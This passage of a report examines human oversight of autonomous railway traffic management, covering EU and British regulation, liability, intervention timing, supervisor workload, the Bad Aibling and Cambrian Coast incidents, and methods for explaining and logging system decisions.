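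**Paragraph 5** requires two people to confirm certain results, but only for remote biometric identification.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even full adoption of Article 14 would leave this requirement out, because Article 26 is in a part of the Act that Article 106 does not mention. The railway's own rules therefore matter more than the Act for the person at the desk.

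### Safety management and competence

The EU's Railway Safety Directive, (EU) 2016/798, makes infrastructure managers and train operators responsible for operating their parts of the system safely and controlling the risks. Each must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibilities, training staff and managing change. An infrastructure manager also needs a safety authorisation from the national safety authority. These duties apply to a traffic management system whether or not it contains AI.

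A 2018 regulation on these management systems, (EU) 2018/762, requires the company to identify the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed for each safety-related task. It must select and train staff accordingly, keep their competence up to date and assess it periodically. For a supervisor of autonomous traffic control, the company would first have to define the task. "Monitors the system" would be too vague to test, but an assessor could use a simulator to test whether the supervisor recognises within a minute that the system is sending trains towards a failed signal, and diverts them.

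EU law provides a common licence for train drivers but none for signallers, dispatchers or supervisors. National rules and the companies set the details, so the same job could require quite different qualifications on either side of a border.

In Britain, the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (ROGS) set special rules for safety-critical work. This includes signalling, passing on communications and any other activity that can control or affect a train's movement, if it could significantly affect people's safety. Employers may give such work only to people whom an assessor has found competent and fit, and they must keep records, monitor those people's competence and manage fatigue.

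A supervisor who can hold a train probably does safety-critical work even on a shift without interventions, because the definition depends on what the activity can affect. Competence is harder to assess in a supervisor than in a signaller, whose normal work provides plenty of evidence, because a supervisor may go weeks without having to intervene, the most important part of the job.

### Who approves the change

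Infrastructure managers assess most changes themselves. Under the EU's common method for evaluating risk, the company proposing a change first decides whether it is significant for safety. If it is, an independent body must assess how the company has handled the risk. The national safety authority must authorise new or upgraded trackside signalling before it goes into service, and a substantial change to the operation may require an update of the manager's safety authorisation.

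A software update can alter how the system orders trains without changing any of the signalling. If the manager also judges the change not significant, it may not need approval from any outside body. Who examines the system therefore depends partly on whether the railway treats train ordering as a matter of safety or only of punctuality, much as it does under the AI Act.

In Britain, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) issues safety authorisations and also authorises new, upgraded or renewed infrastructure. The Department for Transport is responsible for the policy and legal framework for infrastructure authorisations. ORR's guidance on signalling risk, *Command, controlling and signalling*, already identifies the transition from older to newer systems as a source of danger.

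### Britain's plan for existing rules

In January 2026 three British ministers asked the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) to explain how it would enable safe innovation with AI. ORR replied with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). It will apply its existing frameworks and does not intend to write technology-specific rules. ORR describes its role as making sure the use of AI in regulated activities stays transparent, governable and auditable.

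Two of the six actions are directly relevant to traffic control. ORR undertook to publish a Digital Safety Strategy with a Strategic Risk Chapter, which sets out where the industry should focus. Both are meant to explain how companies should bring digital risks, including those from AI, into their safety management systems. ORR also plans to update its guidance on ROGS and the common method for evaluating risk by the end of December 2026. A review of ROGS had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance, so part of the task is to publicise them.

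In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) promised the first two documents, the strategy and the risk chapter, by the end of September. Neither seems to have appeared by the first week of October. ORR had sought a consultancy in November 2025 to help develop them. It valued the contract at £25,000 before tax (Office of Rail and Road, 2025), a modest sum for work meant to shape its approach to digital systems across the industry.

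The plan's other actions are less direct. By the end of March 2027, ORR is to report on the use of AI in its authorisation process and on whether regulatory sandboxes would help. It expects to learn from trials, including one on network operations, organised by GBRX, the British railway's strategic technology body. It will also use AI to analyse passenger complaints and will look into releasing anonymised or synthetic data. The plan does not define what a supervisor must be able to do, so a British railway introducing supervised autonomy would have to work that out and justify it under the general duties.

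### Regulators elsewhere

The EU Agency for Railways normally drafts the technical specifications that the Commission adopts, so it will probably write the first version of any oversight requirement that comes through Article 106. The requirement would fit naturally in the specification on operation and traffic management, which already deals with staff and procedures.

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration has concentrated on the dispatcher. Its 2024 rule on dispatcher certification, 49 CFR Part 245, required railroads to have programmes for training, testing and certifying dispatchers. A person who issues or changes movement instructions clearly needs a certificate. It is less clear how the rule applies when software corrects a conflict without involving a dispatcher, as Union Pacific's planner reportedly can.

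At a press conference on 20 August 2026, an official said that China's National Railway Administration would issue "guiding opinions" on AI and railways (安, 2026, *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*). Her safety examples were about detection. For instance, software analyses images from 56,000 cameras along high-speed lines to find people and objects on the track. She gave no rule for systems that decide the order of trains.

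### Who answers for a harmful decision

If an autonomous system sends a train into a smoke-filled tunnel and passengers are injured, the infrastructure manager, the supplier and the supervisor could each be held legally responsible, alone or together.

The infrastructure manager's position is the clearest, because safety law makes it responsible for controlling the risks of its operation even when it buys a system from someone else. Regulators can also prosecute. In April 2026, the Office of Rail and Road reported that the company that runs the Channel Tunnel had been fined £2.25 million after pleading guilty to safety failings that seriously injured an engineering surveyor. Passengers seeking compensation would often turn to the train operator first. The international carriage rules that EU passenger law largely adopts make the operator liable for injuries from railway operation without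 proof of fault, and they treat the infrastructure manager as one of the operator's helpers. The operator can then try to recover the money from the manager.

The supplier may be liable if its product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or caused the harm, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. In the tunnel case, if the supervisor ordered the train to wait and the software lost the command, that looks like a defect. If the supplier had stated plainly that the system receives no information about smoke and that staff must hold trains themselves, the supplier would have a better defence.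 The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims remain under national law.

Supervisors risk criminal prosecution as individuals. In February 2016, a signaller at Bad Aibling in Bavaria was distracted by a game on his phone and authorised a train to pass a signal at stop onto a single track that another train was using. Twelve people died, and a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide.

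He had given the authority himself, whereas a supervisor in the tunnel case would be accused of failing to stop a decision made by software. To prove negligence, prosecutors would generally have to show that the supervisor could have recognised the danger, had a command that would hold the train, and had enough time to use it. If the railway had assigned one person more trains than anyone could watch, the same evidence would count against the railway.

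## Intervening: who may override the system, how, and by when

A supervisor who sees the system about to make a bad decision needs a command that changes the decision and enough time for the command to take effect. Suppose the system plans to send the express through the junction first because its data omit the freight train's reserved path further on. The supervisor knows about the path and wants the freight train to go first.

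### From changing a priority to stopping traffic

The mildest intervention is to change a priority or a threshold. If the system must delay either a freight train by 3 minutes or an express by 4, and it weights all minutes equally, the express goes first. Once a freight minute counts more than one and a third times as much as an express minute, the freight train goes first. The new weight also reverses other close decisions between freight and express trains in the area, so before applying it, the system should list the pending decisions that would change.

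A supervisor can also forbid one action, such as sending trains into a tunnel. The system must treat the ban as a fixed constraint, because a large enough saving in delay would outweigh a penalty. If a ban leaves a train without a workable route, the system should hold the train, at a platform if possible, and alert the supervisor. When a ban protects people, signallers already have simple ways to enforce it outside the planning software, such as blocking the control that sets a route.

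Replacing one decision is more precise. The supervisor orders "freight first" at this junction, for these two trains. In an optimiser, the order fixes one yes-or-no variable, and the solver plans all the other trains around it. With a learned policy, engineers can block the agents from taking actions that the order rules out. But the agents may have met few such situations in training, so a separate check for deadlock would be sensible. The system then shows the predicted increase in total delay, here one minute. The supervisor can weigh that minute against the 25 minutes missing from the system's calculation.

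The supervisor's chosen train order should also stay fixed until the freight train has cleared the junction. Planning software recalculates often as trains move, and if it starts from scratch each time, it will soon rank "express first" best again and reverse the supervisor's decision without alerting anyone. If the freight train breaks down before it reaches the junction, the express will wait needlessly, so the system should raise an alarm and propose a new order. The railway must decide beforehand whether the system may act on its proposal if nobody answers.

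Taking over an area goes further. The system stops requesting routes inside the boundary, but keeps planning for the trains outside and shows when they will arrive. It must also display every route it has already requested in the area, because the interlocking will still hold those routes. (A takeover forced by a failure is harder, since the person does not choose the moment.)

The strongest intervention is to stop traffic. A supervisor should be able to do this without first reading a forecast of the delay. Afterwards, the system should show where each train has halted and which ones are in tunnels. It must keep other trains from approaching the stopped trains from behind, and it must not restart traffic by itself.

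### Research on intervenability

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats intervention as a temporary change to what an automated system does. An emergency stop ends the operation and may require a laborious restart, while a reconfiguration changes the system permanently. One example Herrmann gives is the automatic emergency brake in lorries. Some drivers switch it off near motorway entrances, where cars pulling in trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the brake for a set time and signal when it was active again.

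Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they take, in six levels:

1. pausing the system or rejecting its decision
2. taking over control or modifying a single decision
3. changing data, thresholds or rules for the current case
4. changing them to explore what happens
5. changing them for future cases
6. influencing several processes that affect one another

On a railway, this order is almost the reverse of the order of severity. Stopping traffic takes one command and little planning, while setting a new threshold requires thinking ahead about dozens of trains. A supervisor under pressure may therefore stop everything because that is easiest.

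The interface should show everyone affected when an intervention begins and ends and who is in control. It should also let people undo an intervention and record their reasons. If supervisors keep making the same correction, somebody should reconfigure the system. These recommendations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them together. Herrmann derived the levels from psychological theory and knew of no complete interface of this kind.

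Automatic expiry works for a changed priority, which somebody might otherwise forget to cancel, but it would not suit every railway command. A ban on entering a smoke-filled tunnel, for example, should stay in force until a responsible person has confirmed that the tunnel is safe.

### The last time to decide

Every intervention takes some time to work. Mussi and colleagues describe the resulting limit for electricity grids, where an operator has to relieve an overloaded line before it disconnects automatically:

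**last time to decide = deadline − lead time**

The lead time runs from the start of the action to its effect. The freight train arrives at the junction at 10:00, and its driver needs to see a proceed signal well before that. Suppose the route must be set by 9:58 and setting it takes 30 seconds. The supervisor must then decide by 9:57:30. If the system shows the conflict at 9:50, the supervisor has 7.5 minutes to notice it, understand it and choose, compared with 1.5 minutes if it appears at 9:56.

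The 30-second figure applies only if the supervisor can set the route directly and the points are free. If the supervisor has to telephone a signaller first, the lead time includes the call. Cancelling a route takes longer still, because the interlocking may delay the route's release. The times in the table are based on an assumed one-minute call and two-minute release delay.

| What has to happen | Lead time | Last time to decide | Time left if shown at 9:50 | Time left if shown at 9:56 |
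|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the freight train's route | 30 s | 9:57:30 | 7.5 min | 1.5 min |
| Telephone the signaller, who sets it | 1 min 30 s | 9:56:30 | 6.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Cancel the express's route, wait for release, set the new one | 2 min 30 s | 9:55:30 | 5.5 min | None |

Suppose the system requests the express's route at 9:56. Until then, the supervisor can prevent the request. After that, the new order would have had to begin at 9:55:30, half a minute before the system acted. The override button still works, and the interlocking will put the express's signal back to stop, but the freight train can no longer get its route in time, so the supervisor may delay both trains.

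A right to override is useless if the system commits the route before the supervisor can judge the decision. For each decision, the display should show when the system will request the route as well as when the train will arrive. The supervisor needs to act before the last time to decide, or before the system requests the route if that comes sooner and cancelling would take too long.

### How many decisions one person can review

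Even a long interval does not help if the supervisor is busy with other conflicts. Suppose each review takes 2 minutes. Twenty conflicts an hour then take 40 minutes, leaving 20 for telephone calls and other work. Forty conflicts would take 80 minutes, so one person could not review them all.

The practical limit is lower than the 30 reviews that would fill the hour. If conflicts appear at random and the supervisor takes them in turn, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 2 minutes at 20 conflicts an hour, so the supervisor finishes the review about 4 minutes after the conflict appears. At 25 conflicts an hour, the average time from appearance to finished review rises to 7 minutes, nearly all of the 7.5 minutes available at the junction. At 28, it is 16 minutes. Real waits are longer because conflicts tend to cluster, with one late train causing several. The conflict that appears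 at 9:56 leaves only 1.5 minutes, too little for a full 2-minute review even when no other conflict is waiting.

A railway can respond with *review by exception*, in which the system acts on most decisions without review and passes on only those that meet certain criteria. If it passes on one in four of the 40 conflicts, reviews take 20 minutes an hour. The criteria are hard to choose. A rule that flags only large delays would miss the junction, because the two orders differ by just 1 minute in the system's data. The rule could flag close decisions instead, since one missing fact can change them. That would catch the junction, but most close decisions matter little and would fill the queue again. Better criteria might include missing data, a cancellation, a train held in a tunnel or an action that is hard to reverse. Each added criterion can produce more alerts, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy*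 warns that a stream of alerts can overload operators and slow their response.

None of these criteria catches a problem that the system has no data about and that does not show in its plan. So the supervisor still needs some time to look at traffic the system has not flagged.

*Delayed commitment* addresses the other constraint. The system shows its decision at 9:50 but does not request the route until it has to. This does little harm when nothing else depends on the route. Otherwise, waiting uses up the spare time that would absorb a delay if the points moved slowly, and planning traffic in neighbouring areas may require a firm decision. Showing conflicts earlier also gives supervisors more time, but distant predictions are less reliable, so they would spend some of their 2-minute reviews on conflicts that would have resolved themselves. Neither measure raises the number of conflicts one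 person can review in an hour.

If the load is still too high, the railway has to limit what the system may do alone. It could give each supervisor a smaller area, or require approval for certain decisions, such as sending a train towards a failed signal. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues for mandatory approval of decisions with serious consequences and supervision alone for routine ones. Approval also takes time, so the system needs a safe default for when no answer comes, such as keeping the train at its platform.

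Capacity planning has to start from days with serious disruption. A desk that handles five conflicts an hour in normal traffic may have forty after a signal failure, when the system is most useful but controllers have little time to review its decisions. A railway that claims a person oversees every decision should be able to state the maximum number of conflicts per hour at which this remains true.

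### What the signaller bypassed at Bad Aibling

An override that comes too late at the junction delays trains by minutes, but overriding the interlocking led to a collision that killed twelve people on 9 February 2016, on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. The official investigation report, Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), reconstructs the events.

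One signaller controlled the stations at Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor from a panel at Bad Aibling. An eastbound and a westbound train were timetabled to pass each other at Kolbermoor. The signaller mistakenly thought they would meet at Bad Aibling, and before 6:38 he set the westbound train's route out of Kolbermoor. He then realised his mistake and changed the eastbound train's track at Bad Aibling, but overlooked the route he had already set at Kolbermoor.

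When the signaller tried to clear the eastbound train's exit signal, the interlocking correctly blocked the command because it had reserved the single track for the westbound train. He took this for a fault and tried to release the track with an auxiliary button, which had no effect. If he had pressed it together with the button for the opposite direction, the signal at Kolbermoor would have gone back to stop.

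He then used the substitute signal, a light that authorises a driver to pass a main signal at stop. He lit it twice for the eastbound train, first at the station exit and then at a signal further along. The equipment required the circuit that moves the points to be blocked at the exit, and a train to be occupying the section before the second signal. Neither condition depended on whether a train was coming the other way.

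From then on, the lock against opposing trains no longer protected the eastbound train. The train protection was working on both trains, but both drivers had permission to proceed. The rules were the only remaining safeguard, and they required the signaller to establish that no opposing train had a claim to the track. Instead, he pressed a button that tests whether the track is clear, which the rules forbade in that situation. The track was clear because the westbound train was still standing at Kolbermoor.

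The rules also relied on a second person. On lines without an indicator of the permitted direction, the signaller had to notify the neighbouring signaller, who would block the opposing route and confirm the block. At Bad Aibling, one man filled both roles. Even if the fault had been real, he should have ordered the eastbound driver to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction, but he did not.

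The eastbound train left Bad Aibling at 6:43:38. The westbound train stood at its platform for another 84 seconds, and returning a signal to stop could have kept it there. The eastbound train then made a stop before the second signal and left at 6:45:41, 75 seconds before the trains collided.

In that last interval, the signaller could intervene only by radio. He had recognised his mistake and made an emergency call, which he repeated when the drivers did not react. Both calls went to trackside staff instead of the trains because he had pressed the wrong one of two similarly labelled buttons.

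The dispatcher had stopped playing the game on his phone at 6:40:47, before he lit the substitute signals. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that the game distracted him but does not think it alone explains the accident. The panel gave poor information about why the interlocking had blocked his command. It did not show which direction the single track was set for, and the lamps for the locked section lit up for both directions at once. A 1984 instruction had called for such installations to be upgraded, but set no deadline.

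### How far the authority should reach

The case for giving supervisors broad authority is good because they learn things that the system does not know, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which its decision will be wrong. A limit that prevents foolish overrides may later prevent a necessary one. Article 14 of the AI Act would also support broad authority if railway law adopted it. Railways even need ways to bypass the interlocking, because one failed detector could otherwise strand passengers between stations.

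The Bad Aibling collision is an argument for technical limits on overrides. The signaller was qualified, had passed his recent assessments and was not overloaded, yet he overrode equipment that was right. Signallers there were not using the substitute signal out of habit. They had used it twelve times in about three months, including twice that morning, and the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung found plausible reasons for the other ten uses. A record of sensible use therefore gives little assurance that the next use will be sensible. Pachl points out that German signallers could bypass all the technical protection with a single action. A counter recorded each use, which helps investigators afterwards but does not prevent a collision.

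The two cases mostly concern different commands, so they conflict less than they seem to. A mistake about the order of trains usually causes only delay, so authority to change the order can be broad. Authority to hold a train can be broader still, although even a stop can do harm if it leaves a train in smoke. A command that lets a train move when the interlocking has blocked it removes the interlocking's protection, so it needs the tightest limits. The traffic management system should have no access to this command, and a supervisor's general right to override the system should not include it.

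German rules have moved in this direction. Since 2018, the first train that a signaller admits by such an authority must run on sight. When a signal will not clear, the signaller must first assume an operational reason, such as another train's route, and may assume a fault only after ruling out such reasons. Both rules came from Switzerland. Pachl writes that the decisive errors in two other German incidents in 2017 also occurred while staff were working out why a signal would not clear.

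Running on sight would have slowed only one of the two trains at Bad Aibling, because the other had a proceed signal and could have continued at normal speed. The collision might have been less severe, and the signaller would have had longer to reach the drivers, but the trains might still not have stopped in time.

A technical limit could go further and prevent the substitute signal from lighting while the interlocking holds a route for an opposing train. This would have prevented the collision, but it would also block the signal when the interlocking wrongly still holds a route for a train that has already passed, which is the kind of fault the signal is meant for. Staff would then need a slower procedure, preferably one in which a second person checks the other end of the line. The investigators recommended reviewing the conditions under which the signal can light and adding technical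 or operational safeguards, but did not specify which.

Such safeguards reduce punctuality, and some railway staff complain that fallback procedures are needlessly slow. Pachl answers that if procedures meant for rare faults noticeably delay traffic, the railway should reduce the faults.

### When orders conflict

Supervised autonomy adds another source of instructions to a railway that already has several. The supervisor may want a freight train to go first while the signaller, who knows that people are working on its track, refuses the route. The system may also request a route that the supervisor has just forbidden.

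A workable rule is that the more restrictive order takes effect at once and stays in force until the person responsible for it lifts it. The signaller's refusal therefore stands even if a more senior supervisor disagrees, and a supervisor's ban overrides the system's request. Once the train is safely held, the signaller and supervisor can discuss the order, and the system should plan for the train to stay where it is until they agree.

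In some conflicts, neither side's choice is more restrictive. For example, the supervisor may want the freight train to go first while the signaller wants the express to. Either order is safe, but waiting for agreement delays both trains, so one person needs the final say. This should normally be the supervisor, who sees more of the network. Where two supervisors' areas meet, the railway has to choose in advance which of them decides.

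Drivers may always stop for a danger they can see, whatever the signal shows. When a driver makes an unplanned stop for people on the track, the system may record only that the train is stationary. If it treats this as an ordinary delay, it may send the next train along the neighbouring track, past the same people. The driver's emergency call has to reach the signaller, who must be able to block both tracks directly, without approval from the software.

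Permission to move needs the opposite rule. Only the signaller should be able to authorise a driver to pass a signal at stop, using the set procedure. A supervisor who telephones the driver directly to get the train moving may not know why it was stopped, so the driver should refuse to move on that call and contact the signaller.

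## Explaining decisions to supervisors and investigators

A supervisor has to notice that a decision is bad before overriding it. At the invented junction, where the system plans to send the express ahead of the freight train, the supervisor needs answers to several questions, and an investigator may later need to know what happened. Answering each question requires a different method.

| Question | Method | Answer at the junction |
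|---|---|---|
| What will the system do next? | Displayed plan and forecast | It will request the express's route at 9:56 |
| Why this order and not the other? | Contrastive explanation | Express first causes 3 minutes of delay, freight first 4 |
| How certain is the choice? | Uncertainty estimate | Freight first becomes better if the express is over 30 seconds later than forecast |
| What happened? | Decision log | The data, plan, commands and replies, with times |

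### Showing the plan and the alternative

The simplest aid is to show supervisors the plan before the system acts on it. Dispatchers already use time–distance diagrams, in which each train is a line whose slope shows its speed. If two lines cross where there is only one track, the trains are in conflict, and the redrawn lines show how the system will resolve the conflict. The diagram should mark the routes the system has already requested and any line that has moved since the last calculation. Otherwise a supervisor who checked the plan at 9:50 may not notice at 9:55 that the order of trains has changed.

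Automatic route setting in Britain does not show which route it will set next, so signallers predict its choices from experience. In the integrated display that Zieger and Richta describe for DB InfraGO, a warning sign appears at the station where two trains conflict, and the dispatcher clicks on it to see the proposed change.

A plan does not include the reasons for the decisions in it. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and an explanation that answers this is called *contrastive*. An optimiser can produce one by rerunning the calculation with the order of the trains reversed. The rerun takes computing time, so the optimiser should do it in advance for close decisions.

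A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change in the data, usually the smallest, that would reverse the decision. Suppose the express arrives *a* minutes after 10:00. Sending it first delays the freight train by *a* + 2 minutes, and sending the freight train first delays the express by 5 − *a* minutes. The two delays are equal when *a* is 1.5. The system expects the express at 10:01, so the freight train should go first if the express arrives more than 30 seconds later than expected.

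A useful message to the supervisor would combine both kinds of explanation:

> Sending the express first delays the freight train by 3 minutes, while sending the freight train first delays the express by 4 minutes. Sending the freight train first becomes the better option if the express arrives after 10:01:30. This comparison does not include the freight train's path beyond this control area. The route request is at 9:56.

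A supervisor who knows about the freight train's reserved path can see at once that the comparison leaves it out. Software can list the limits its designers know about, such as the area boundary or the end of the forecast, but not everything missing from its data.

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, engineers can run a simulator twice from the current traffic situation, once with each order. This shows what each order would lead to, but not why the policy selected one over the other.

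### What a list of feature weights leaves out

Many explanation tools instead list how much each input, or feature, contributed to the output. For the junction, the list might be train category 45%, current delay 30%, time needed at the junction 15% and time of day 10%. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates each feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it, for many combinations of the other features, and averaging the differences. *Explaining decision making in railway route decision using SHAP* (2025) applies the method to the choice of train routes.

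The list leaves out the freight-first plan, so the supervisor cannot see that it would cause only one minute more delay. It also does not show which train loses time or what would reverse the choice. The reserved path is missing without any warning because it was never an input, and only inputs have weights.

Feature weights can even misdescribe the model. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) warns that SHAP is likely to give a poor picture of a model's decision process when features are correlated. Train category and top speed are correlated, for example. To isolate the effect of speed, common versions of SHAP run the model on an express with a freight train's top speed, a combination that hardly exists. Engineers can still use the weights to look for faults, such as the time of day having far more influence than it should.

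### How certain the choice is

A forecast can easily be wrong by more than the 30-second margin at the junction. Suppose the express is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 10:00 and 10:02. There is then a 75% chance that sending it first is the better choice. For real traffic, software can repeat the forecast with many plausible running times and count how often each order is better. The railway can later check these estimates against the actual arrival times. About three in four of the decisions rated at 75% should have been right.

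The optimality gap does not measure this kind of uncertainty, because the solver calculates it for a single forecast.

For neural networks, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe certificates that guarantee the same output as long as the input changes by less than a stated amount. If that amount is too small, the system can switch to a fallback or call a person. They also recommend defining the conditions a system was designed for, so that software can detect when the system is operating outside them.

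These methods can only measure uncertainty in data the system has. If holding the freight train makes it miss a reserved path that the system doesn't know about, freight first is the better order even if the express is on time, and the 75% is meaningless. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI system's predictions, but that this alone did not improve their decisions. They suggested that people may also need knowledge the system lacks. A railway supervisor often has such knowledge, but needs to see where it is relevant.

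### What signallers understand about automatic route setting

Some of the most detailed evidence from railway control rooms concerns automatic route setting, which is much older software. In 2018, researchers from Dublin and Nottingham published a study of its use in four British signalling centres. They observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

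The signallers spent an average of 9% of the time intervening, with individuals ranging from 1% to 19%. The researchers compared those who intervened most with those who intervened least, taking account of differences between desks. Those who intervened least trusted the system more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly.

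The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than competence for trust in a real safety-critical system. The evidence is suggestive but weak, since the main comparison involved only 13 people. With 19 statements and three types of behaviour, there were 57 comparisons. Nine looked significant, when about three would be expected to by chance. The study also cannot show whether understanding led signallers to intervene less, or whether their interventions were necessary.

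Supervisors' reports of their own understanding may be unreliable. The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not show which route it will set. Some may have become so good at predicting it that they felt informed. A railway should therefore test understanding by asking supervisors to predict what the system will do, especially during disruption, when the signallers in this study thought it performed badly.

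There is little evidence on newer systems. Dispatchers who use DB InfraGO's assistant can anonymously rate each recommendation with a thumbs up or down, but the ratings only show whether they like the advice, not whether they understand it. The AI4REALNET project has an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 indicators which, according to CORDIS, includes protocols for measuring trust and workload. By the first week of October 2026, the project did not seem to have published results from tests with railway dispatchers.

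A study outside the railway comes closer to measuring whether explanations help people correct faulty plans. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) gave 28 employees of the company Terranova work schedules that were impossible or inefficient. It measured how quickly and accurately they repaired the schedules with and without a tool that explained the problems. The employees did better with the tool. However, the study compared the whole tool with no tool, so it does not show how much the explanations contributed.

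### When an explanation supports a bad decision

An explanation can make a bad decision more convincing. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the results. Similarly, a supervisor at the junction could accept "3 minutes instead of 4" as a good reason to send the express first because the arithmetic is correct, even if the decision is bad.

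In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who received the advice and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

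Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI if they make its decisions easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 across five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the answer easy to verify.

Supporting people before they decide may also help. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert an aircraft. Some received a recommendation, and others received continuous support in assessing their options. Continuous support helped pilots consider factors that the system did not cover, and they decided faster when they had both continuous support and a recommendation.

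None of these experiments tested people supervising a system that acts by itself. Such a supervisor has no advice to accept and lets a bad decision through by doing nothing. Requiring the supervisor to decide first would take too long for every conflict, but a railway could require this in simulator training and for a few important decisions. The junction message's line about missing data should help as the maze explanations did, because checking whether a freight train has a reserved path is quicker than working out the best order. The message also has to be short, since reading it uses some of the time available to intervene.

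Mentioning such limits once in a training course is not enough. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had participants rate a simulated AI that detected people near railway tracks. An instruction video explained that the AI could not judge danger, but the detected people's position relative to the tracks still affected the ratings more than any other factor. Supervisors could similarly forget that a traffic management system receives no information about smoke, so the display should remind them when it matters.

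### Green flags on the Cambrian line

The displayed information discussed so far has been correct, if incomplete, but a display can also be wrong. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without speed restrictions that the control centre's display showed as active. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h instead of 30. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains the failure.

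The line uses in-cab signalling, in which a computer sends each train its movement authority and permitted speed by radio. The previous evening, this computer had detected a conflict between movement authorities and restarted itself, as its designers intended. The restart erased seven temporary speed restrictions that gave people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains. A separate server should have sent the restrictions again, but part of its software had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database.

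The same part of the software supplied the signallers' display. It sent new data only when something changed, so when it stopped, the display kept showing the old picture, with a green flag for each restriction. The button for resuming service also became available, although the server should have blocked it. Automatic checks covered the server's connections to the display and to the signalling computer, which were both working, but no check covered the part that had failed. An error message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

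The restart procedure required signallers to compare the display with a printed list of restrictions. The supplier relied on this check to make up the difference between the server's SIL 2 design and the SIL 4 required for controlling train speed. The check could not do this because the display depended on the software being checked. Neither of the two requirements documents had explicitly called for a separate data path.

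The supplier had made the equivalent computer on a French high-speed line safer by changing it to keep speed restrictions during a restart. It considered the change unnecessary in Wales because signallers there checked the display, so the technical weakness remained.

On the Cambrian Coast line, three trains passed before the driver of the fourth reported a fault. Staff then had to enter all the restrictions by hand after every restart and verify them with a test train. They later switched to a second restart and an independent check using a data logger. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not depend on such procedures. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter on behalf of the Office of Rail and Road, lists this recommendation as "Closed".

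### Showing the actual state

The Cambrian display showed what should have been true after the restart. Similarly, when a display shows that an autonomous system is holding a train, it may mean only that the plan is to hold it. The supervisor needs to see what is actually happening, and better evidence of that would be reports from the interlocking that the signal is at stop and from the detection equipment that the train is standing in front of it.

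The display should receive these reports by a path that bypasses the planning software, and show the intended and confirmed states separately. According to RAIB, either separate data paths or monitoring of the failed software would have prevented the loss of the Cambrian restrictions. The display should also show how old each report is. If no new report arrives within a set time, the train's status should change to "unknown", because a lack of new data can mean either that nothing has changed or that the software has stopped.

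Supervisors need confirmation that their commands have taken effect. If a supervisor bans trains from a smoke-filled tunnel, the confirmation should come from the equipment that blocks the route, because a message that the planning software has stored the ban does not prove that the signals protect the tunnel. Before the system enters service, engineers should stop each software component and check that the display shows the failure.

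Sensors can also be wrong, for instance when a track circuit breaks. But if the plan and the sensor reports disagree, the supervisor at least knows that something needs checking.

### What a decision log has to keep

Investigators never established for certain why the Cambrian server failed. While restoring service, a signalling technician deleted the database on the advice of the supplier's engineer, and newer data overwrote the event logs. Neither Network Rail, which runs the line, nor the supplier had given them guidance on what to save. The supplier later had to build a replica in a laboratory and reconstruct how its own software worked. RAIB recommended a procedure for preserving such data on the Cambrian lines. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a 2021 letter from the Office of Rail and Road, lists that recommendation as "Implemented".

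An autonomous traffic management system should save its log automatically and on separate equipment, so that a restart cannot erase it. For the junction, the log should contain the train positions and forecasts the system used, the software version, the penalties for delay, the chosen plan and the best alternative. It should also contain the route request, the interlocking's reply, and what the supervisor saw and did. All the clocks have to be synchronised, because a command can be too late by only a few seconds.

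Keeping only the input data is not enough, because recalculating the plan later may give a different result. DB InfraGO's solver stops after 60 seconds, and a faster computer might find a different plan in that time. A learned policy that selects actions by probability can also choose differently when engineers run it again on the same data.

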